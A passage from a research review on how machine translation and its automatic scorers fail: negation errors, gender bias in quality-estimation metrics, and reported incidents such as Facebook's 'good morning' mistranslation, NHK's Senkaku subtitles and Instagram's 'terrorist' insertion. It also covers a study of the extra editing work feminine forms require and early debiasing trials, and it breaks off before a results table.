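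*It's not a Non-Issue* (2020) reanalysed official WMT rankings and found evidence that negation causes particular trouble. Among systems that translated Estonian into English in 2018, the best one had a standardised quality score of 0.34 on sentences without a negation and 0.23 on sentences with one. A system from the Japanese institute NICT fell from 0.26 to 0.15 and dropped from second place overall to fourth on the sentences with negation. A system ranked fifth overall rose to second on those sentences because its score hardly changed. This evidence is limited because the systems are old and a lower score doesn't prove that a system lost the "not". Sentences with a negation may be harder for other reasons, such as length.

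Reversals are too rare in normal output to collect easily, so some researchers insert them deliberately. *SynCED-EnDe 2025* (2025) used a language model to add errors to German translations, instructing it, for example, to flip a negation or remove a safety warning. The test set has 1,000 sentence pairs, half of which contain an inserted error, and people checked every label. Such a set can test programs that detect critical errors, but it can't measure how often translation systems make them.

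Scores for word overlap are nearly blind to a lost "not". The usual form of BLEU is

BLEU = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

Here p₁ is the share of words in the translation that also occur in the human reference, p₂ is the same share for pairs of adjacent words, and so on up to p₄ for sequences of four. The factor b lowers the score if the translation is shorter than the reference. For a translation of c words and a reference of r words, b is e^(1 − r/c) if c < r and 1 otherwise.

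Suppose the reference translation of a witness statement is "The witness did not see the defendant at the house on Friday evening." System A outputs "The witness did see the defendant at the house on Friday evening," which reverses the testimony. System B outputs "The witness did not see the accused at the house that Friday night," which keeps the meaning in slightly different words.

| | System A | System B |
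|---|---|---|
| Single words | 12 of 12 | 10 of 13 |
| Pairs | 10 of 11 | 7 of 12 |
| Sequences of three | 8 of 10 | 5 of 11 |
| Sequences of four | 6 of 9 | 3 of 10 |
| Length factor b | 0.92 | 1 |
| BLEU, out of 100 | 77 | 50 |

The wrong translation scores 27 points higher because BLEU gives "not" no more weight than "on" and penalises B for each of its three harmless substitutions. Researchers also usually calculate BLEU over a whole test set, so one reversed statement among a thousand sentences would barely change the score.

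## Checks on the automatic scorers

BLEU compares a translation with a human reference. Quality estimation uses no reference. A program takes the source s and the translation h and returns a score, QE(s, h). Developers train most of these scorers on human-rated translations. Others are general language models prompted for a score.

Gender bias in a scorer can make comparisons between systems unfair. A system that translates an ambiguous "doctor" as "la dottoressa" can score lower than one that writes "il dottore". The bias also affects the translations themselves, because developers use scorers to choose which sentence pairs to keep for training, and some systems generate many translations and return the one with the highest score.

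### Scores for masculine, feminine and neutral versions

Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues (2024), in *Watching the Watchers*, tested 11 scorers on professional translations that differ only in their gendered words. When the English didn't specify gender, most scorers gave the masculine version a higher average score in most languages. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *FairQE*, found the same with newer scorers. Depending on the scorer and language, the feminine version got between 90% and 99.9% of the masculine version's score.

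Even small gaps like these matter when many translations score near a cut-off. For English to Italian, Zaranis and colleagues applied a typical training-data threshold of 0.8 to the scores of CometKiwi 23 XXL, a widely used type of scorer. The threshold kept 75% of the masculine versions and 63% of the feminine ones. Suppose 52% of the translations of some ambiguous phrase are feminine before filtering. After filtering, 0.52 × 0.63 = 0.33 of the original set remains as feminine translations and 0.48 × 0.75 = 0.36 as masculine ones, so the majority becomes masculine. A system that always picks the most likely form would switch from always feminine to always masculine.

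The effect on final outputs was less clear. Zaranis and colleagues used TowerInstruct to generate 50 translations of each ambiguous sentence and kept the one with the highest score. The surplus of masculine over feminine forms was 45.7 points without this step, 46.8 with CometKiwi 22 as the scorer and 43.5 with CometKiwi 23 XXL. Yet the XXL version had the stronger masculine preference in the paired test, so that preference doesn't reliably predict how a scorer will affect a system's output.

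They also tested sentences with a gender cue, where only one version is correct. The table gives the share of cases in which the scorer did not rate the correct version higher, and the error rate for women divided by the error rate for men.

| Scorer | Errors, cue in the sentence | Women / men | Errors, cue in the sentence before | Women / men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi 22 | 11% | 1.70 | 19% | 6.68 |
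| CometKiwi 23 XXL | 7% | 0.87 | 14% | 4.85 |
| xCOMET XXL | 8% | 1.32 | 20% | 5.47 |
| MetricX 23 XL | 12% | 1.19 | 28% | 1.60 |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 1.15 | 44% | 2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | 74% | 1.13 | 88% | 1.22 |

Mistral looks fair only because it seldom scores the two versions differently. When the cue was in the previous sentence, it gave both versions the same score 85% of the time, which counts as an error. GPT-4o did so 38% of the time. The large ratios for the first four scorers also call for some caution. These scorers are built for single sentences, so the researchers put the previous sentence in front of the source and a machine translation of that sentence in front of the translation. The machine translation may have contained wrong masculine forms.

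Most scorers also gave gender-neutral translations lower scores than gendered ones. This is weaker evidence of bias, because a neutral version often rewords more of the sentence, and some of those changes may make it clumsier or less faithful.

### GAMBIT+

The largest test of this kind, *GAMBIT+* (Filandrianos, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues, 2025), extends the English texts about 436 occupation groups that Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues used to test translation systems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated the texts into Finnish and Turkish, which have no grammatical gender, to add two source languages. It also translated them into 11 languages with grammatical gender, including Arabic, Greek, Icelandic, Russian and Spanish. For each of these 11, it wrote a version with the occupation in one gender and then, in a separate session, a copy with only the gender changed. The researchers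 dropped any text whose two versions were identical in even one language. That left 8,771 texts in each of 33 language pairs, or 289,443 cases.

A newer Claude model compared the two versions in a tenth of the data. It found no difference except gender in 87% of the Icelandic pairs and in 91% to 98% of those in the other languages. The researchers read about 100 of the pairs it had rejected and found that most were fine.

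Ten scorers from the 2025 WMT competition then rated both versions. Since nothing in the source indicates a gender, the two scores should be about equal. They differed significantly for every scorer and language, though with thousands of texts even a tiny difference is significant. To compare scorers with different scales, Filandrianos and colleagues divided the gap by the scorer's range R:

Δ = |score of masculine version − score of feminine version| / R × 100

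The average ran from 3.1% for a scorer called Polyic-3 to 104% for UvA-MT. A gap between two scores can't exceed the full range of scores, so R must be something narrower, perhaps a range of averages. The ranking of scorers by this measure is therefore doubtful. The absolute value also removes the direction of the gap, so a scorer that favoured either gender at random would still get a positive Δ.

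The results by occupation are the most informative, and they show which version scored higher. Averaged over all scorers, the masculine version scored higher by 18% of the range for ships' engineers and 16% for plumbers. The feminine version scored higher by 7% for fashion models and for childcare workers. Secretaries had the tenth-largest feminine lead, at only 0.8%, so few of the 436 groups can have had a larger one. Translation systems showed much the same pattern on the English texts. A scorer with this pattern will give a system higher scores for defaulting to the masculine.

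Many of these languages conventionally use the masculine for an unknown person, but that can't explain why the scorers' preference follows stereotypes, since the convention would apply to plumbers and childcare workers alike. Some of the feminine versions are unusual, which could also affect the scores. The Icelandic ones add "Frú" (Mrs) to "professor", and the masculine ones add "Herra" (Mr), although the English has neither.

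Texts with more gendered words had larger gaps with every scorer, although the correlation was only 0.02 for some and reached 0.47 for UvA-MT. Gaps were also larger on average for English sources than for Finnish or Turkish ones. That may be an artefact, because the English averages include UvA-MT, which has results only for English sources and had by far the largest Δ.

### Newer scorers and a correction

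Results for one scorer or language often don't hold for others. When the English source made the gender clear, Jang and colleagues found that the smaller version of MetricX 24 ranked the correct Arabic translation higher in 34% of cases, and the larger version in 94%. CometKiwi 22 did so in 99% of cases in German and 55% in Hindi.

Their remedy, FairQE, adds a language model that finds the gender cues, writes versions of the translation in the other genders and gives its own score. The system measures bias, B, from how much the conventional scorer's marks change between versions, and combines the two scores:

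final score = w × language model's score + (1 − w) × conventional score, where w = B / (1 + B)

If the versions get equal marks, B is 0 and the conventional score is unchanged. In an ambiguous sentence, a gap of 0.02 between the marks gives a B of 0.1 with the paper's settings, and the language model's score then counts for 9%. With CometKiwi 22 as the conventional scorer, accuracy in Hindi rose from 55% to 74%. Overall agreement with human ratings of German translations also rose, from 0.74 to 0.81, but a language model prompted to list errors reached 0.83 without the extra steps.

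The speaker's voice may be the only sign of gender in a sentence like "I'm happy", but most scorers don't receive the audio. In *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation*, Züfle, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested scorers on 1,612 pairs of translations from MuST-SHE. BLASER 2.0, which processes the recording itself, scored the translation with the right gender higher in about 52% of pairs, little better than chance. A speech language model that received both the recording and the transcript did so in 37% to 43%. After further training on human ratings, the model's general agreement with people rose from 0.38 to 0.50, but it scored the right gender higher in only 6% to 8% of pairs. Most of these failures are probably ties, which count as wrong.

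### Undetected gender in WinoMT

Manna and colleagues counted translations with no detectable gender as errors when they scored models on WinoMT. Some of these are real failures, such as when the translation leaves the person out. In others, the scoring program matches the wrong word, or the grammar tool can't determine the gender. For example, Italian "l'insegnante" (the teacher) has the same form for a man and a woman.

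The last column below excludes these cases by dividing the published accuracy by the share of translations with a detected gender. Manna and colleagues don't report the share of mBART translations without a detected gender, so the table shows results for two possible values.

| Model | Published accuracy | No gender detected | Accuracy without these cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 48.9% | 9.4% | 54.0% |
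| TowerBase | 47.4% | 10.3% | 52.8% |
| TowerInstruct | 58.6% | 12.8% | 67.2% |
| mBART, if 5% undetected | 60.9% | 5% | 64.1% |
| mBART, if 12.8% undetected | 60.9% | 12.8% | 69.8% |

Manna and colleagues point out that the order of the first three models doesn't change. But mBART's published lead over TowerInstruct would disappear if its undetected share were below about 9.4%. The problem also affects comparisons between men and women. TowerInstruct's accuracy for men was 7.9 points below Llama 2's. If undetected cases are equally common for both genders, leaving them out shrinks that gap to 5.6 points.

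### When only the key word is wrong

General quality scores can be high even when a translation contains a serious error. For the Omnilingual MT project, Alastruey and colleagues manually compared automatic scores with human ratings for translations between Swedish and English and between Italian and Romanian, in both directions. The scores usually fell, as they should, when a translation was invented or meant the opposite of the source, but they stayed too high when only one key word was wrong. In one case, a Swedish sentence about a growing cucumber became an English sentence about a tomato. The rating guidelines give this a 2, below the 2.5 that the team treats as passable.

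A slur is often such a word. If a translation replaces it with "person", almost everything else can still be correct. The scorers were also poor at judging register, meaning how formal or rude a text is. A Swedish translation of "Sorry man, I am going to Shirdi" lost the word "man" and with it the informal tone, but still scored much higher than people rated it. A softened insult therefore combines two kinds of error that the scorers handle poorly, a change to a single word and a change in register. Names carry a similar risk, because replacing one person's name with another's changes only a word or two. The finding on negation is more reassuring, since these scorers seem to detect a reversed meaning far better than BLEU does. But the team gives no error rates, and four language directions among European languages are a narrow basis for these findings.

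The problem extends to pronouns across sentences. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) tested translations of short English texts, such as one that mentions an architect and "her" day, then the architect and "her" career. People counted how many individuals each Arabic, Russian or Romanian translation seemed to describe. Models with high quality scores did not necessarily preserve the number of individuals in the English text.

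Scorers are also less reliable where there is little training text. In the Omnilingual MT evaluation, the best rank correlation between CometKiwi and human ratings was 0.54 for translation between well-resourced languages and 0.33 between the others. *XQ-MEval* (2026) found that nine scorers give inconsistent scores across languages even when translation quality is the same, so an average score over many languages can be misleading.

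### False alarms about toxicity

The share of false alarms from a word list varies widely by language. In the 2022 HolisticBias scan, it ranged from none in Spanish to 59% in simplified Chinese.

The published AUC for the classifier OmniTOX doesn't directly give a false-alarm rate, but we can roughly convert it. We assume that the scores of toxic and harmless sentences form two bell curves of equal width, and set the threshold so that 1% of harmless sentences are flagged as toxic. For the last column, we also assume that one sentence in a thousand is toxic.

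| | AUC | Toxic sentences caught | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 30 languages | 0.97 | 65% | 6% |
| Average | 0.86 | 21% | 2% |
| Worst | 0.66 | 4% | 0.4% |

Under these assumptions, if the best and worst languages contained the same number of insults, a scan would find about 15 times as many in the best. The AUCs are uncertain because 28 of the 30 languages had only 137 to 245 test sentences each. Alastruey and colleagues add that English and Spanish supplied about 40% of the training examples, which may tilt the classifier towards Western ideas of what is offensive. The classifier also scores each sentence separately, so it can miss abuse that depends on the previous sentence.

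### Language models as judges of gender

Because word-matching programs leave some translations unscored, *Fine-grained Gender Control in Machine Translation with Large Language Models* proposed using a language model as judge, which needs no reference translation or list of gendered words. Such judges can work well on a narrow question. In the mGeNTE study, Savoldi and colleagues found that GPT-4o correctly labelled 92% of translations as neutral or gendered, while the open model Qwen 2.5 72B was right 85% of the time. On a score that weights both labels equally, regardless of how often each occurs, GPT-4o got 0.87 and Qwen 0.80, so each model was less reliable on one label than its overall accuracy suggests.

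The prompt also affects how accurately a model scores translations. Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-as-a-judge Approach for Scalable Gender-Neutral Translation Evaluation*, tried two ways of prompting five models. All five were more accurate when they labelled each phrase about a person before labelling the whole sentence.

Judging is harder in freer text. In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026), two people and GPT-4o-mini labelled the main character's gender in 160 texts that models had written in several languages. The two people agreed on 83% of the texts, with a kappa of 0.73 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Adding GPT-4o-mini as a third rater lowered kappa to 0.60, so it agreed with the people less than they agreed with each other.

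*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) notes that judges can also favour their own output or that of related models, and that their verdicts can change with the prompt or the order of the options. GAMBIT+ risks such favouritism because one Claude model checked another's work, although the researchers' own reading suggests that the judge was too strict.

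### Human checks to look for

The most useful check is to have people read a sample of translations in each language, including some that the tool didn't flag. Reading only the flagged ones reveals false alarms but not missed cases. The sample also has to be large enough, because if people read 100 unflagged translations and find no insults, the true rate among unflagged translations could still be about 3%.

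At least two people should label the same items independently, because their agreement shows how clear the task is. Researchers should also report how many translations their tool could not score, separately for each system and gender. If they use a language model as the judge, they should test it on real translations in the languages under study, and it should preferably come from a different model family than the systems it rates.

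Someone should check the source labels too. One English sentence that the linguist labelled for Rescigno and colleagues starts with "Many of the women working with me" and then refers to them as "they". A program that accepts only "he" and "she" as cues would treat "they" as ambiguous and not count a masculine translation as an error.

Human references need the same checks. For its 2026 scorer competition, WMT (2026) provides references that are machine translations corrected by people, or selected by people or programs. If the correctors keep an unsupported masculine form because it is grammatical, a scorer that relies on the reference will treat the feminine alternative as a deviation.

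## Reported incidents and studies of the people affected

Evidence of what happens to people who rely on machine translation comes from news reports of individual errors and from studies that observe users at work. Tests and automatic scores assess only the translations.

### An arrest over a morning greeting

On 15 October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph on Facebook of himself smiling next to a bulldozer in Beitar Illit, an Israeli settlement in the West Bank. His Arabic caption meant roughly "good morning". Facebook automatically translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, according to a Haaretz report summarised in Gizmodo's *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates ‘Good Morning’ as ‘Attack Them’*.

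Israeli police arrested him on suspicion of incitement. Magid (2017) writes in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post* that no officer who knew Arabic had read the post. The officers connected the translation with the bulldozer because attackers had used such vehicles before. They discovered the mistake while questioning him and released him after several hours.

Police confirmed the mistaken arrest but would not confirm or deny the rest of Haaretz's account, according to Arab News' *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017). Facebook's response supports that account. Necip Fazil Ayan, an engineering manager at the company, told Gizmodo that its systems had misinterpreted the post, and apologised to the man and his family. He said Facebook had taken steps to address the problem but didn't explain what had caused it.

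Magid points out that only one letter separates the greeting from "hurt them", while Arab News reported no similarity between the two. Commenters on *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, examined the word in the screenshot, يصبحهم, which is apparently short for a spoken blessing that wishes people a good morning. Replacing one letter gives يذبحهم, "he slaughters them", and dropping one gives يصبهم, which can mean "hurts them". Another commenter found a rare dictionary sense of the original verb, "to attack by morning". The greeting is probably more common in speech than in formal Arabic, so the training text may have contained few examples of it.

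Facebook confirmed none of these explanations. If the system confused two similar words, it would have made the same error for anyone who typed the greeting, and a stereotype about Palestinians may have played no part. The error could still be unfair to speakers of Arabic dialects if systems translate their everyday words less reliably than formal Arabic.

### The Senkaku Islands in NHK's subtitles

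NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, used to offer automatic subtitles in nine languages for live streams of its English television channel. Jiji Press' *NHK ends AI-based multilingual subtitle service* (2025) describes how software produced English subtitles from the audio and Google's translation service then translated them.

On 10 February 2025, the channel's report on China's reaction to a summit between Japan and the United States mentioned the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China also claims. The Chinese subtitles used the Chinese name, as in "Diaoyu Islands in Okinawa Prefecture", according to The Japan News' *Senkaku Islands Referred to as Diaoyu Islands in Subtitles of NHK Report* (2025). An NHK employee noticed, and the broadcaster ended the service in all nine languages that day. Its president, Nobuo Inaba, said the translations had proved unstable and that NHK urgently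 needed to develop its own system.

The service had displayed a notice that the translation was automatic and might be incomplete, according to Yahoo News Japan's *NHK to end multilingual subtitle service* (2025). NHK also checked the previous week's subtitles and found similar errors from the preceding four days.

These reports give no technical cause, but a likely one is that "Diaoyu" is the usual name in Chinese text. A system that picks the most likely words would choose it, much as it chooses a masculine form for an engineer. Many Chinese readers would consider the name correct, but the subtitle put China's name for disputed territory into a report by NHK, a Japanese broadcaster.

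NHK had already had a scandal over the same islands in August 2024, when a Chinese newscaster working for the broadcaster called them Chinese territory on air. NHK apologised and ended the newscaster's contract (The Japan Times, 2024). The Japanese government then issued a formal warning (Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *NHK's Problems Related to International Radio Broadcasting, etc*, 2024). This history may help explain why NHK shut down an entire service over a place name, although NHK said the reason was the quality of the translations.

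### Two failures in Burmese

Facebook's translations from Burmese have hidden a call to murder and added an obscenity. Reuters found a post from August 2017 that said "Kill all the kalars that you see in Myanmar" and added that none should be left alive. "Kalar" is a pejorative for the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. Facebook translated the post into English as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar."

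This is an extreme case of deleted toxicity, which can lead a moderator to leave a threat online. Reuters published its investigation in August 2018, after some 700,000 Rohingya had fled Myanmar in a year, according to The Star's *Facebook removes Burmese translation feature after Reuters report* (2018). Arab News' *Facebook removes Burmese translation feature after anti-Rohingya posts* reports that Facebook switched off Burmese translation on 28 August and that a spokeswoman said the article and user feedback had prompted the decision.

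A Facebook official told Reuters that the company's systems had difficulty with Burmese script because of the way computers often display its fonts. The official was talking about detecting hate speech, but unreadable characters would cause problems for a translation system too.

Facebook later restored the feature. When China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Myanmar in January 2020, the office of the country's leader, Aung San Suu Kyi, posted a statement about the visit on her Facebook page. Facebook's English translation repeatedly called him "Mr. Shithole". A headline from the news journal Irrawaddy became "Dinner honors president shithole". According to the Reuters report, reprinted by The Wire as *Facebook Says Technical Error Caused Vulgar Translation of Chinese Leader's Name* (2020), Google's translation service didn't make the same error. Facebook apologised and said it had fixed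 the problem. The known consequence was public embarrassment, and China's foreign ministry declined to comment.

Facebook said its system had no entry for Xi's name in Burmese and guessed at a translation. When the company tested similar Burmese words beginning with "xi" and "shi", they produced the same obscenity. A correspondent quoted in Language Log's *President Shithole* (2020) said the Burmese spelling of the name sounds like a string of words for excrement and the anus.

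The error resembles the failures with unfamiliar names in the round-trip tests described earlier, where a person called Journee became "girls", except that here the closest match happened to be obscene. The explanation suggests that opinions about Xi in the training text played no part.

### "Terrorist" in Instagram profiles

In October 2023, users found that Instagram's translation feature could insert an accusation of terrorism into translations of their profiles. One user's profile text consisted of the English word "Palestinian", a Palestinian flag and an Arabic phrase that means "praise be to God". Instagram translated this as "Praise be to god, Palestinian terrorists are fighting for their freedom." The user tested the feature after a warning from a friend and posted the result on TikTok.

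Meta, which owns Instagram, apologised and said it had fixed a problem that "briefly caused inappropriate Arabic translations". Six days later it still hadn't explained the cause, according to 404 Media's *Instagram Is Hiding Its 'Palestinian Terrorists' Translation Problem Inside a Black Box*. Arab News' *Instagram issue apology for labeling some Palestinian user-profiles as ‘terrorist’* (2023) reports that Meta attributed the error to a bug.

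Of all these incidents, this one is the best evidence of a stereotype. 404 Media reported that the same user also tried the Arabic phrase on its own and got "Thank God", so the accusation appeared only when the profile also contained "Palestinian" and the flag. Gabriel Nicholas of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US research and advocacy group, argues that the system must have learned the association from its training data, since nothing in the profile suggested terrorism. This is plausible because the web contains many racist statements about Palestinians.

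But the comparison changed both the word and the flag at once, and didn't include another nationality. The profile also mixed English, Arabic and an emoji, and such unusual input may make a system more likely to invent text. Translating otherwise identical profiles with other nationalities and their flags, many times each, could test for a stereotype, but outsiders could no longer do this once Meta had changed the system. Even during the episode, the translation changed after the user posted the video, becoming "Palestinian terrorists", the flag and "Praise be to Allah".

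Nicholas and a colleague, Aliya Bhatia, told 404 Media that they couldn't be certain of the cause because Meta discloses so little. They didn't know whether any bias was in the English data, the Arabic data or somewhere else, and the best remedy depends on where it was.

### Why people act on bad translations

The Israeli police had a short, readable translation and a photograph that seemed to fit it. Two American cases show in more detail how officials use such translations, because courts examined the exchanges. This account comes from rpstranslations (2026), in *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories*, a blog for professional interpreters, who have a stake in the subject.

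In 2017, a Kansas state trooper used Google Translate to ask a driver who spoke little English, "Can I search the car?" The Spanish version was "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", which is closer to "Can I look for the car?" The driver agreed, and the trooper found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine. A federal court ruled in 2018 that the driver had not clearly consented to a search, and excluded the evidence.

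In Pennsylvania in 2018, another trooper passed a phone back and forth with a Spanish-speaking driver. The translation app left some long answers untranslated and turned part of one answer into "a bear for the girl the suitcase with the coat over coat". The trooper continued and obtained what he took to be consent, although he had professionally translated consent forms in his vehicle. In 2021, an appeals court upheld the exclusion of the evidence.

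Both cases show that a translation error can affect someone's legal rights, though neither involved a stereotype or offensive language. The Kansas error was hard to notice because the Spanish sentence was fluent. In Pennsylvania the output was obviously faulty, but the trooper still relied on the app. People therefore accept bad translations for reasons other than fluency, probably including convenience and the lack of an interpreter.

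A general warning helps only a little. NHK told viewers that the subtitles were automatic, but not which words were wrong. Someone who can't read the source has to accept or distrust the whole translation unless they can ask a person who knows both languages. Israeli police consulted such a person too late to prevent the arrest.

### What incidents leave open

Reported incidents show that harm occurs, but not how often, because an error becomes news only if someone notices it, objects and gets a reporter's attention. "Mr. Shithole" was bound to attract attention, but a threat translated as a mild complaint could easily go unnoticed. News reports probably over-represent absurd errors, famous people and large companies as a result.

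For the same reason, the number of incidents involving Facebook and Instagram doesn't show that Meta's translations are worse than others. A fair comparison would need the number of translations each company produces and an equally thorough search for errors. NHK searched on a small scale after its employee noticed the island name, and it quickly found earlier errors.

### The extra work of correcting feminine forms

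User studies can measure burdens too ordinary to be reported in the news. *What the Harm?* (Savoldi and colleagues, 2024) examined whether correcting a machine translation about a woman takes more work than correcting one about a man. In the study, 88 people corrected Google Translate output from English into Italian, Spanish or German. Most were professional translators, including volunteers from the European Commission's translation service, and 14 were Italian high-school students.

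The sentences came from two collections described earlier, the Wikipedia texts of *MT-GenEval* and the TED talks of MuST-SHE. Each of the six experiments used 250 sentences. In five of them, the English didn't reveal the person's gender, and one editor had to make the translation feminine and another masculine. In the other, the English contained a cue such as "she" or "he".

Every editor worked on both feminine and masculine versions, in blocks of about 15 sentences, and the order varied between editors. No editor corrected the same translation twice, because the second attempt would have been easier. The researchers told the editors which gender to use but not the purpose of the study, and asked them to make only essential changes.

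The researchers recorded editing time and HTER, a measure of how much of the text people changed:

HTER = number of edits / number of words in the corrected translation × 100

The table shows the total editing time (in hours and minutes), the HTER and the number of sentences edited for each set of 250 sentences. F stands for feminine and M for masculine.

| Editors and text | Time, F | Time, M | HTER, F | HTER, M | Edited, F | Edited, M |
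|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals, Italian, Wikipedia with a cue | 2:58 | 2:11 | 8.2 | 5.2 | 142 | 83 |
| Professionals, Italian, talks without a cue | 2:33 | 1:27 | 8.1 | 3.2 | 226 | 58 |
| Professionals, Italian, Wikipedia without a cue | 2:38 | 0:57 | 16.5 | 5.5 | 243 | 70 |
| Professionals, Spanish, Wikipedia without a cue | 2:13 | 1:13 | 14.9 | 5.8 | 242 | 93 |
| Professionals, German, Wikipedia without a cue | 2:12 | 0:30 | 15.6 | 2.5 | 228 | 40 |
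| Students, Italian, Wikipedia without a cue | 2:08 | 0:29 | 13.2 | 1.8 | 242 | 38 |

The table uses 2.54 for the masculine HTER in German instead of the 5.47 printed in the paper, because the paper's average and percentage difference both imply 2.54.

Feminine versions took more time and more edits in every experiment, and all the differences were statistically significant. On average, editors spent 2 hours 27 minutes on the feminine versions, 2.2 times as long as the 1 hour 8 minutes they spent on the masculine ones. The average edit rate (HTER) was 3.2 times as high. The paper's summary gives the figure as "four times the editing operations", which is close to the average of the six experiments' individual ratios.

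The main cause is the masculine default. Most translations of the ambiguous sentences were already masculine, so the editors who needed masculine forms often had nothing to change. The gap was smallest when the English contained a cue, even though those sentences had the most gendered words. The feminine versions still took 36% longer to edit, so Google Translate had not used the cues reliably.

In the Italian Wikipedia sentences without a cue, the extra work took 101 minutes per 250 sentences, or about 24 seconds per sentence. At that rate, a woman correcting a 20-sentence biography of this kind would spend about eight minutes more than a man. This measure avoids much of the dispute over baselines, because she has to make these corrections regardless of how many women work in her occupation.

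The students' feminine versions took 98 minutes longer than their masculine ones, almost the same gap as for the professionals. The students fixed little except gendered words, so they spent less time than the professionals on both versions, and the gap was larger in percentage terms, with the feminine versions taking more than four times as long as the masculine ones. The students' results may therefore be the best measure of the work that gender errors alone create.

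The times probably overstate the relative gap somewhat, because sentences that needed no editing counted as taking no time, although someone had to read them. If reading each unedited sentence took five seconds, the ratio for the professionals' Italian Wikipedia sentences without a cue would fall from 2.8 to 2.2.

### Who bears the cost

A person who can't correct a translation may pay someone else to do it. The researchers estimated prices for the professionals' Italian work, using averages for a set of 250 sentences with 5,629 English words. They started from a market rate of €0.09 per word for a full translation. Under one common scheme, editors who correct a translation earn 35% of the full rate if its HTER is below 10, and 40% if it is between 10 and 20.

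The average HTER was 4.6 for masculine versions and 10.9 for feminine ones, so the prices are

masculine: 5,629 × €0.09 × 0.35 = about €177

feminine: 5,629 × €0.09 × 0.40 = about €203

The customer would pay 14% more for the feminine version. Under another scheme, the rate doesn't depend on the number of edits, so both versions cost €177 and the translator isn't paid for the extra work.

Under both schemes, the translator would earn less per hour for the feminine versions. Those versions took 78% longer to edit in these three Italian sets, so pay per hour of recorded editing would be 36% lower than for the masculine versions even with a 14% price increase, and 44% lower at a fixed rate. Both schemes also give translators a reason to leave some errors uncorrected.

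The 14% price difference depends on the feminine HTER being just above the threshold of 10. If a slightly better system lowered the HTER to 9.9, the difference would disappear, but most of the extra work would remain. The prices were also calculated, not taken from records of what customers paid.

### Automatic scores as a guide to effort

The researchers also compared these burdens with a common automatic measure of gender bias, the difference between BLEU scores against feminine and masculine reference translations. This measure correlated only weakly with the differences in editing time and number of edits. COMET, a neural scorer that usually agrees with human ratings more closely than BLEU, did no better. A developer could therefore reduce the measured bias without saving users a similar amount of work.

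The weak correlation with HTER is the more surprising result, because BLEU and HTER both depend on differences in wording. Editing time is harder to predict from wording, since an editor may need several seconds to find one wrong word ending.

The findings of *What the Harm?* may not hold for other translations. Every sentence in the study contained at least one word whose gender mattered, which is realistic for biographies and CVs but not for most text. The researchers tested only Google Translate and three widely supported languages, and excluded general language models such as ChatGPT. They also limited the task to masculine and feminine forms, because participants' familiarity with non-binary forms would have varied.

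Most participants were professionals who knew which gender to use. A woman who doesn't read Italian couldn't find the errors in her Italian biography, so she might send an employer a text that describes her as a man. The harm to her could be greater even though she would spend no time editing.

### How rarely researchers involve users

Before their experiment, the researchers searched a large archive of language-technology papers and found 105 on gender in machine translation, published up to April 2024. Only 24 had involved people in assessing bias. In 18 of these, the people, often linguists, evaluated translations. Five were surveys of groups that the technology might affect. In the remaining one, Gromann and colleagues worked with affected communities and other interested parties to set priorities for gender-fair translation.

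All five surveys concerned non-binary or gender-neutral language. For example, Lauscher and colleagues asked how systems should translate new pronouns, and Amrhein and colleagues asked whether people would accept lower overall quality in exchange for more inclusive wording. Such surveys can show what people prefer, but not how much time they lose to errors. The researchers believed theirs was the first study to measure this lost time for women and men.

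## Trials of changes to training

Better training could spare users much of this correction work. A trial needs to measure at least bias and general translation quality, because a change that fixes pronouns can make the rest of the translation worse.

### Speaker tags

A system needs to know the speaker's gender to translate "I'm happy" into French. Vanmassenhove and colleagues, who had labelled the Europarl corpus with speaker information, added "FEMALE" or "MALE" to the start of every English sentence. For each of ten language pairs, they trained one encoder-decoder model on the tagged text and another on untagged text for comparison.

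In French, BLEU rose from 37.8 to 39.3. It rose from 37.3 to 38.6 for sentences in which a woman says "I", and from 39.0 to 39.7 for the equivalent sentences by men. Italian and Danish gained 0.3 points each, and Finnish lost 0.5. The other six languages showed no significant change, including Spanish, which marks the speaker's gender much as French does.

Correct endings can't explain most of the French gain, because few sentences in Europarl use "I". The researchers found that the tagged system also chose different words. In their data, men use "crois" (believe) more than women do, while both use the less assertive "pense" (think) about equally often. A system that learns such habits from the tag could make a woman sound more tentative in French than she did in English, and its BLEU score would rise if the reference translation did the same.

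The tagged system still made some errors, such as using the masculine form of "embarrassed" for a woman. It also needs information about the speaker, and *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a literature review, warns that this can be expensive to obtain. One tag per sentence does not help when a sentence mentions both a man and a woman.

### Debiased word embeddings

A translation network represents each word as a list of numbers, its embedding. Embeddings learned from news text place "receptionist" close to "female". One way to remove such an association is to find a direction g, of length 1, that separates words like "he" and "she", and subtract each word's component along it:

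w′ = w − (w · g) g

In 2019, Escudé Font and Costa-jussà compared ordinary word embeddings with two debiased versions in a translation network. The debiased versions did not reduce translation quality, according to *How to keep text private?* (2022), a review of privacy methods. They improved results on English-to-Spanish sentences with one occupation and one pronoun, which is a very easy test. Gonen and Goldberg argued the same year that such methods hide the bias in embeddings without removing it, since stereotypically female words still cluster together.

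### Swapped genders and 388 balanced sentences

Another approach is to add a copy of each gendered training sentence with the genders reversed. A program can reverse the English by swapping "he" with "she" and making similar substitutions. The translation has to change too, which is much harder in a language with many gendered endings. In *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, Saunders and Byrne used their existing system to translate the swapped English sentences. If the system used masculine forms despite the new "she", the resulting training pair was faulty.

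They compared this with a much smaller intervention. They wrote two sentences for each of 194 occupations, such as "The engineer finished his work" and "The engineer finished her work". They then continued training the finished system on these 388 sentences and their checked translations, which took minutes instead of hours. The table gives WinoMT accuracy, with BLEU on general text in brackets.

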